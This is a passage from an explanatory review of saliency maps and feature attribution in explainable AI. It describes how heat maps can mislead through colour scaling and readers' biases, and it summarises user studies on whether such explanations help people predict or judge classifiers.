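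Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this last objection with a proof and with experiments. For a very simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they proved that under mild conditions the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether each method's scores could show which direction of change in a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments tested only single pixels. People read heat maps by region, and the experiments do not show how often a real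 network's heat map would mislead them when they do.

The theorems mean that a method's good mathematical properties are not a reason to trust it for a particular question. Bilodeau and colleagues write that without strong knowledge of the classifier and the data, there is no way to know in advance which method will work. They propose instead to state the question exactly and test the classifier directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. For a ten-pixel watermark and a classifier whose output does not change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which the classifier is sensitive to the watermark, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so a user cannot vary the whole picture this way and must first suspect those ten pixels.

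## How people turn a heat map into a reason

Even when a heat map is faithful, its reader has to judge from the colours which regions matter, and then work out what about those regions influenced the classifier. The drawing software's settings affect the first step, and the reader's own expectations affect both.

### The same scores in different colours

Suppose an attribution method has scored five regions of a chest X-ray, as in the table below (the numbers are invented). The software first normalises the scores by dividing them by the largest one, here 10. It then picks a lower limit $p_0$ and an upper limit $p_1$ and turns each normalised score $t$ into a colour strength $s$ between 0 (blank) and 1 (deepest red):

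$$s = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{t-p_0}{p_1-p_0}\right)\right)$$

Clipping hides everything below $p_0$ and gives everything above $p_1$ the same deep red. If the two limits are equal, the result is a mask, which shows each region either fully or not at all.

| Region | Score | Full range ($p_0=0$, $p_1=1$) | Clipped ($p_0=0.2$, $p_1=0.4$) | Mask at 0.5 | Full range, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
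| Hospital tag | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lung | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Edge of the heart | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shoulder | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Diaphragm | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

When the colour scale covers the full range of values, the tag stands out and a reader would probably suspect a shortcut. After clipping, the tag and the lung are equally red, and since the lung is much larger, the reader may conclude that the classifier mainly uses the lung. The mask shows only the tag. If the software ignores whether values are positive or negative, the diaphragm looks like the second most important evidence for pneumonia, although it counted against that diagnosis.

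Normalisation also makes a region's colour depend on the other regions. If another patient had the same scores but no tag on the X-ray, the largest score would be 4 instead of 10. With colours spread over the full range of scores, the lung would then be deep red instead of pale, although its score is the same. The choice of colours also affects which regions look alike. If the scale switches from blue to yellow at 0.35, the lung (0.4) and the edge of the heart (0.3) look very different, while the edge of the heart and the shoulder (0.1) look similar.

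Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how such choices affect people's judgement. They computed Grad-CAM maps for photographs that came with an outline of one object, and recruited 90 people, about half online and the rest college students. A third of the participants saw the maps as heat maps, a third as contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third as masks. In each of 60 trials, a participant looked at nine versions of one map, drawn with different limits, and picked all those that captured the object well. The researchers used maps that fitted the object imperfectly because they expected the display to make no difference when the fit was obviously good or bad.

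The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but as the overlap between map and object increased, the number of versions that participants accepted rose almost twice as fast for heat maps and contours as for masks. Zhao and colleagues think this is because viewers of a heat map can discount a pale patch beside the object, whereas a mask gives every visible patch the same weight.

Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled past the object, but only 2.41 when it covered just part of it. They also preferred maps with most of the score in a few concentrated regions to scattered ones. For maps that spilled over, they tended to accept versions in which the lower limit was set higher, which trims the colour back towards the object. A developer who sets the limit by eye can therefore make a map look better aligned without changing the scores.

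This experiment measured whether viewers thought a map looked right, not whether they understood the classifier. But the preference for maps that extend past the object could mislead someone looking for shortcuts. A viewer with this preference might well accept a map that covers both a horse and the photographer's tag next to it, and might reject one confined to the horse's head, even though the head is a good basis for recognising a horse.

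### Influences other than colour

A heat map over a text seems harder to misread, because each word has a single colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read even these colours correctly. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words in various shades of red, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The workers believed that the shades explained the decisions of a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but the researchers had assigned the shades at random. The colours were therefore the only information about importance, and no other property of a word should have affected the 7,500 ratings.

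Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each property and allows for differences between participants and between sentences. The shade had by far the largest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word, up to about eight letters, and then fell again. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
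- Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones.
- A word with the same shade got a higher rating if the other words in the sentence were paler.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of positive and negative words suggests that participants mixed up what mattered to the program with what would have mattered to them. Some of their comments support this. One participant rated a full stop 3 because it was unclear why it should be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

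Two follow-up studies confirmed only part of this list. In one, 25 German speakers rated German sentences, believing that the program was checking facts. Word length, sentence length and the upward drift again affected their ratings, as did capital letters, word position and grammatical role. In the other, 60 people rated English sentences coloured with real integrated-gradients scores. Word length and a word's shade relative to the other words still had an effect, but sentence length, drift and positive or negative meaning had no significant effect. Word length is therefore the best-supported distortion. The evidence that people's opinion of a word affects their reading of the heat map comes from one study and from participants' comments.

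The last study also tested two remedies. When the researchers replaced the colours with a bar chart, in which the bars for long words are no bigger than those for short ones, the effect of word length disappeared. They also tried correcting the colours, using the statistical model from the first study to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate. They made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker. This removed the upward drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues suspect that beliefs influence people so differently that a correction would have to adapt to each reader.

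### From a place to a reason

Even a reader who interprets the colours of a heat map as intended learns only where the important regions are. Rudin printed nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Someone who sees only the husky map can easily supply a reason for that answer, such as the shape of the ears or the markings on the face. But almost the same map would have accompanied the answer "flute", so the reason comes from the reader's knowledge of dogs, not from the map.

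Rudin objects that researchers usually demonstrate a method only on the correct label. The maps for all classes may be much the same, even for a classifier that is always wrong, so showing only the map for the correct label can make both the method and the classifier look better than they are. But Rudin grants that heat maps can show which parts of a picture a classifier ignores.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) calls the missing step from a marked region to a reason the interpretability gap. People have to decide what a heat map means, and they tend to assume that the classifier used the feature they would have used. A red patch on an X-ray might contain a cloudy area of lung, the edge of the heart and part of a rib. A doctor who knows that pneumonia makes the lungs cloudy will naturally assume that the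 classifier used the cloudiness. Nothing on the map contradicts this assumption, so if it is wrong, the doctor cannot find out by studying the map more closely.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the transparency, trust and protection against bias that people hope for in decisions about individual patients. *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, an article in the trade publication Health Exec, reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression post-hoc explanations give people that they understand the classifier better.

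### Comparing the map with one's own

The claim that people read their own reasons into a map is testable if one can state what they would have expected to see. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned it into a formula. According to their theory, people start by assuming that a classifier will answer as they would. When they see a heat map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose imagined map is more similar. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, describes the shift:

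$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $e$ is the heat map and $c$ is a possible answer. $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely the reader thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the classifier answered $c$, and $P(c \mid e, x)$ is how likely the reader thinks it is afterwards. The remaining term, the likelihood, depends on how similar $e$ is to $e^P_c$, the map the reader would have drawn for $c$:

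$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, \exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

The sums run over the pixels. For maps without negative values, the similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they mark entirely different pixels. The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to similar things.

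In one trial of their experiment, people had to say whether a network had labelled a picture "quill" or "toaster". Suppose a reader initially gives "quill" a probability of 0.3, and the heat map has a similarity of 0.8 to the reader's imagined map for the quill and 0.2 to the one for the toaster. With $\lambda = 4$, the exponential terms are about 0.45 and 0.04, and the probability of "quill" rises to

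$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.3}{0.45 \times 0.3 + 0.04 \times 0.7} \approx 0.83$$

If the map resembles both imagined maps equally, or resembles neither, the likelihoods cancel and the reader keeps the original belief. So according to the formula, a map that marks only a watermark leaves the reader's belief unchanged, because nobody would draw that map for a quill or a toaster. A real reader might become suspicious, but the theory covers only which of the listed answers people think the classifier gave.

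Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which a standard image network had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw two labels, one of them the true label, and guessed which one the network had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and the researchers used their average answers as the initial belief. Another group of 46 also saw a heat map for the network's decision. To get the imagined maps, the researchers asked 65 other people to outline the object that the true label named, and 72 to outline the regions they thought a "robot" had attended to when it chose the other label. They then averaged the drawings, which left $\lambda$ as the only number to fit to the data.

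People who saw no heat maps guessed that the network had chosen the true label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. This is to be expected if people assume that a classifier classifies photographs as they do. The heat maps partly corrected this assumption. The share of participants who guessed the network's answer rose by about 14 percentage points where the network was wrong and fell slightly where it was right. The maps made guesses worse for 33 of the 89 photographs. The theory predicted well which photographs people would find easy or hard, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual success.

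This correlation is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and some of the agreement must come from the initial beliefs, which are other people's answers to the same photographs. A better test is to compare the full theory's predictions with those from the initial beliefs alone. Adding the comparison step reduced the mean squared error by 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.024. Predictions also got slightly worse when the researchers measured similarity by adding up the differences between pixels instead. These results, which the researchers had planned in advance, show that people behave as if they compared the heat map with one of their own, although they cannot show that any individual does so because the drawings came from other people.

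### Reading a map as confirmation

People can sensibly guess a classifier's answer by comparing its heat map with the one they would have made, but this is a poor way to judge an explanation because it favours explanations that agree with the reader. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this tendency explanation confirmation bias. While preparing their study, they noticed that they were pleased when a heat map marked the words they would have marked and disappointed when it did not.

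In the study, 40 people first answered questions about short texts and justified their answers, either by highlighting words or in writing. Another 136 people then judged whether the answers to eight such questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some of these participants saw the human highlights. Others saw highlights from integrated gradients or from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to language models, or saw only the answer itself highlighted. The remaining groups got written explanations or none. All 136 believed that the answers and explanations came from an AI system.

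Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than either kind of machine highlights. On a five-point scale, the human highlights scored 1.2 points higher than those from integrated gradients. Participants also rated the human highlights higher in quality than those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that people share expectations about which words an explanation should mark, and that the machine highlights did not meet them.

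Highlighting only the answer did about as well as the human highlights, though, so a simpler explanation may be that participants liked being led quickly to the right sentence. The researchers didn't ask participants in advance which words they expected to see, so the study suggests explanation confirmation bias without testing it directly. Participants who trusted the system more tended to judge fewer answers correctly, with a correlation of −0.38. The design partly explains this, because anyone who trusts a system that is wrong half the time will make mistakes.

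González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested the influence of expectations more directly. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. For example, people call the argument "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" invalid more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds, although both are valid. González and colleagues suspected that many tests of explanations reward belief bias. If a program usually gives sensible answers, people can predict them without understanding the explanation.

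In one study, researchers trained a network to answer questions about a text using an unexpected rule. It found the first place in the text where the last word of the question occurred, and gave that word as its answer. Participants had to predict the network's answer, a task known as forward simulation, and saw the real answer after each attempt. Without highlights, they picked the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the network's answer only 16% of the time. They did not discover the rule, even with this feedback.

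Highlights greatly helped participants predict the network's answer, which they did correctly 58% of the time with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. An explanation can therefore overcome a strong expectation, at least when the right response is visible on the page. The highlights covered the ten highest-scoring words, which could include the answer itself, so participants may have learned to pick a highlighted word without understanding why the network chose it.

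Highlights did not always outweigh participants' expectations. In another condition, participants predicted a good network's answers on texts to which the researchers had added the kind of misleading sentence that fools networks but not people. When shown plain-gradient highlights, participants still gave the correct answer (60%) more often than the network's answer (49%).

In a second experiment, participants compared the highlights of two networks side by side and chose the network they thought would perform better. With integrated gradients, they chose correctly 95% of the time when the worse network was the one that repeated the last word of the question. They chose correctly only 52% of the time, no better than guessing, when the worse network was an ordinary smaller one whose accuracy score was about 20 points lower. In this harder comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients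 complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

Participants did much better with plain gradients, with 89% correct in the easy comparison and 85% in the hard one, so people can sometimes tell two reasonable-looking networks apart by their highlights. González and colleagues leave open whether the integrated-gradients highlights were more faithful. If they were, participants dismissed words as irrelevant when the network had used them.

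### Answering questions the explanation cannot answer

In the experiments above, participants had to predict or rate something. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked at what people do when they want to know something that an explanation does not contain. They used credit data, not images. A neural network scored applications for a higher credit card limit using six facts about the applicant, and participants saw three kinds of explanation:

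- *Feature importance* gives each fact a score for its contribution to the result, as a heat map does for the parts of a picture. The researchers used SHAP to compute it.
- A *counterfactual explanation* lists the smallest changes to the applicant's data that would lead to a better result.
- An *ICE curve* (short for individual conditional expectation) shows how this applicant's result would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

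Nine people with no training in machine learning took part in interviews of 70 to 90 minutes. They studied, one at a time, explanations of why an applicant called Alex had scored 31. For each explanation, they said which three facts had affected the score most, whether a certain fact had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that fact's value increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation can answer all four questions.

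The participants generally read correctly what an explanation did show. When it did not contain the answer, they rarely said so, and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked:

| Explanation | Question it cannot answer | People who answered it anyway | Their assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | What if this fact increased? | 4 of 9 | The contribution shows the effect of a change |
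| Feature importance | What could Alex change? | 3 of 9 | The signs show which way to change each fact |
| Counterfactual | Which facts mattered most? | 7 of 9 | The facts that have to change mattered most |
| Counterfactual | Did this fact raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | A fact that has to increase must have lowered the score |
| Counterfactual | What if this fact increased? | 1 of 9 | The effect continues in the same direction |
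| ICE curve | Which facts mattered most? | 9 of 9 | The size or shape of the curve shows importance |
| ICE curve | Did this fact raise or lower the score? | 6 of 9 | The current position on the curve shows the contribution |
| ICE curve | Is this true of other applicants? | 9 of 9 | The trends are the same for everyone |

The mistake in the first row is to assume that a contribution shows what a further change would do. It does not, as the impossibility theorems for attribution methods show. One participant reasoned that because three facts had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should increase them. If the network penalises a large number of loans, this is the opposite of what Alex should do.

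Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they hide details of how they work that a reader needs in order to judge which conclusions are justified. A person who sees a red patch and concludes that the classifier recognised a tumour's ragged border lacks those details too, and is only assuming that the classifier responded to the border.

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations on one dashboard, which did contain the answers to all four questions. This did not reliably correct the mistakes, and in some cases it entrenched them. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the facts by their ICE curves, saw that the feature-importance scores seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the feature-importance scores and relied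 on the ICE curves alone.

A chat program that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help. It never told participants that they had misread the original explanation, so they often kept the misreading. One participant read about feature importance and still wanted to use ICE curves to find out which features mattered most. The interviews covered only nine people, so they can show how such mistakes arise but not how common they are.

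### A guide to what an explanation cannot show

Xuan and colleagues used these interviews to build a chat program that addresses the misreading. It runs on a large language model and has a prepared list of what each kind of explanation is for, how it works and what users cannot infer from it. When a user asks a question, the program checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If not, the program explains why and shows one that can. The design follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily when they learn why it is wrong and get a better idea to replace it.

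The researchers tested the guide online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each saw either feature importance or ICE curves. One group got only a brief note on what the explanation shows. Another used a reduced version of the guide that described what the explanation could not show but offered no alternative. A third used the full guide. In the two guide groups, participants practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. For six of these questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

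The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that participants recognised as such:

| Explanation | Brief note only | Guide that states the limits | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Compared with the brief note, the full guide improved recognition by 37 percentage points for feature importance and 44 points for ICE curves. It also did significantly better than the version that only stated the limits. Learning where to find an answer seems to help people accept that the explanation they are looking at does not contain it.

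Participants who used the full guide also did better on the answerable questions, by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. This suggests that the guide did more than teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which was a risk because the explanation could not answer more than three quarters of their practice questions. Extra practice may account for part of the gain, since people who used a guide spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who had only the note. The test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

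Even with the full guide, people gave an unjustified answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Their sense of understanding also did not reflect how often they misread the explanations. The groups differed greatly in how often they did so, but not significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand.

A similar guide for heat maps would be harder to make. The credit data consisted of six named facts, so the program could match a user's question to an explanation that answers it, but a patch of an image has no name. The guide could point out that the map does not show whether the patch's colour, shape or texture mattered, but finding out would require another method. The guide also takes the scores as given. If an attribution method produced an unfaithful map, the guide would help people read that map correctly without warning them that it misrepresents the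 classifier.

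## What people can and cannot do with heat maps in experiments

People who misread a heat map in some respects may still make better decisions with it than without it. To test this, researchers set tasks with a right answer and, ideally, compare people who see heat maps with people who do not. Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the pictures, and their results depended heavily on the task.

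### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known success comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

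Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, then saw ten of the classifier's decisions. Eight decisions were right. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background in their answers.

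| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The set-up made the snow easy to spot. Snow is familiar, it covers a different part of the picture from the animal, and both of the classifier's errors suggested that it relied on snow. Twelve students had named snow before seeing any explanations. No group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The experiment also did not include a good classifier, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped students recognise a bad one or would have lowered their trust in any classifier.

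### Predicting the classifier's output

Forward simulation tests understanding more directly than a question about trust. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues used it to repeat the husky task, adding the comparison groups it had lacked. In each of three rounds, online workers studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw only the answers, while others also saw heat maps from one of six methods. Another group saw sham maps, which mark whatever stands out in a picture and do not depend on the network.

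Participants saw no maps during the tests, so they could not read the answer off one. The network was wrong about half of the animals in the study, so anyone who just named the animal would do badly.

The researchers added two other tasks. One used leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The other used kit foxes and red foxes, which a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, often confuses. About 240 people per task passed the quality checks, or roughly 30 per group. Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of a method as

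$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

The table shows how often participants predicted the network's answer, averaged over the three tests:

| What participants saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
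| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped most on the husky task, with a usefulness of about 1.34 (82.5/61.6). SmoothGrad also helped significantly, as did occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the score changes. Sham maps did not help, so the benefit did not come from having something extra to look at. These results are better evidence than the original experiment that heat maps can help people discover a simple shortcut.

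The significant gains on the leaves came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Plain gradients had been among the least useful maps for the huskies, so a method's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed there because a map marks a place, such as the ears, but doesn't show what about that place matters. They tested this with an automatic measure of how similar two image regions look to people. The more alike the marked regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the maps were.

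Faithfulness did not explain the differences. The researchers measured it much as Binder and colleagues had, by removing the highest-scoring pixels first. Methods that scored well were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. The comparisons cover only six methods on three tasks, so neither relationship is firmly established.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) objected that the husky classifier was too simple to represent the networks people actually use. They chose a network that recognises 20 kinds of object and recruited 64 people with a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples, half of which the network had got wrong, and predicted whether the network would find a cat (or, in other trials, a horse) in the photograph. Half of the participants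 also saw heat maps for the examples, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Participants with heat maps predicted 60.7% of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Participants were no more confident with heat maps than without.

Participants had the most difficulty predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, but only 46.9% of the cases where it detected an animal that was not there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. They expected the network to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. The experiment was not designed to test whether maps help more with predicting errors than successes.

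The maps had a much clearer effect on what participants talked about. When asked what the network responded to, participants who saw maps mostly named things on or near the animal, such as legs, ears or a saddle. These made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who mentioned the background and colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead readers to overlook properties without a location, such as contrast and brightness.

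### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone who uses a classifier usually sees its answer and has to decide whether to accept it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues studied this decision with 950 online participants, 50 for each combination of task and explanation method. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct, as well as the one they thought the network had chosen. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

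| Participants | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the single prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's class out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Participants believed two thirds of the wrong predictions about birds and only a slightly larger share of the right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They had no comparison group without maps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to base its judgements on. The study therefore cannot show that the maps made people more trusting, but it does show that the maps gave them little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

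When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time, but identified the correct class only 26.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25% in both cases. The maps seem to have helped participants see which class the network chose, but not that the choice was wrong.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without maps. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heat map, each from a different method: Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation (which looks for the small set of pixels that keeps the score highest), or a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw three training pictures instead of a map. Of the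 training pictures with the predicted label, these were the three that the network treated as most similar to the photograph.

A third of the photographs were ones the network had classified correctly and a third were ordinary mistakes. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail. The table gives participants' average accuracy:

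| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar pictures than with Grad-CAM. If the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", for instance, the pictures of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or similar pictures than with the confidence score alone. The small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant.

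Two thirds of the network's labels in this test were wrong, far more than in normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs by weighting each kind of image by its natural frequency. On ImageNet, estimated accuracy was about 87% to 89% for people with any of the three heat maps, compared with 84.8% for those with only the confidence score. Because the prominent-object map helped too, the benefit may have had little to do with explaining the classifier.

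On ordinary dog photographs, a simple rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 81.1% of the time. People shown heat maps and people shown only the confidence score did worse than this rule. Only the group shown similar pictures did better, at 82.9%, though similar pictures hurt performance on the full set.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $r$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the share of right labels a person accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong labels the person accepts. The person's accuracy is

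$$r\,a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

If an explanation makes a person accept more labels, both correct and incorrect, so that $a$ and $b$ each rise by $d$, accuracy changes by $d\,(2r-1)$. If $d$ is 10 percentage points and the network has its normal ImageNet accuracy of about 73%, the person gains 4.7 points without becoming any better at spotting errors. In a test where only a third of the labels are right, the same person loses 3.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that people tended to accept more labels when they saw explanations, except for those shown the prominent-object map, who rejected more. A reported benefit or harm can therefore depend on how many mistakes the researchers put into the test.

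### Choosing a classifier and estimating its accuracy

Developers also use explanations to choose among classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with text, using two classifiers: their existing one for messages about Christianity and atheism, and another trained after they had removed many misleading words. On messages from the original source, the first classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

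Online workers who saw highlighted words from both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the classifier that did better on web pages. Other workers improved the first classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant to religion, which took about 11 minutes over three rounds. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that neither experiment had a group that saw no explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

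In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with some machine learning experience to make a similar choice between two image networks. One network detected buses and trains. The other was supposed to do the same, but the researchers had trained it on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then chose the better network for particular pictures and for use at a station. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer.

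Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw an "oracle" map, which the researchers drew according to simple rules. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer, so anyone who worked out the rules could get a perfect score.

| Maps shown | Choosing the network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
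| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 43 participants in seven groups, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement, so it is weak evidence that maps do not help. The oracle result is more informative because people whose maps contained the answer still got about a quarter of the choices wrong, and they described the maps in widely different ways.

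Maps also distracted some participants from a simple pattern. In the blur task, if a network had found no bus or train in a picture, blurring part of the picture never changed its answer. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. One person with Grad-CAM instead suggested that the network looked for "streaks of similar colour".

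*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a larger experiment. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with heat maps, estimated how often the network classified photographs of that class correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about each of six more.

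| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Best on how many of seven mathematical scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other two methods. For single photographs, Grad-CAM's advantage was significant only over LIME. The advantages are small, and because every participant saw maps, the experiment cannot show that any of the three methods was better than no map.

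The mathematical scores measured, among other things, faithfulness, simplicity and how much of the map fell on the object. Guided backpropagation scored best overall, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether classes with better-scoring maps were easier to judge. Twelve of the 21 comparisons were significant, but in seven of those 12, better scores went with worse estimates. A developer who picks a method by its mathematical scores therefore cannot assume that people will do better with it.

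### Why people like maps that do not help them

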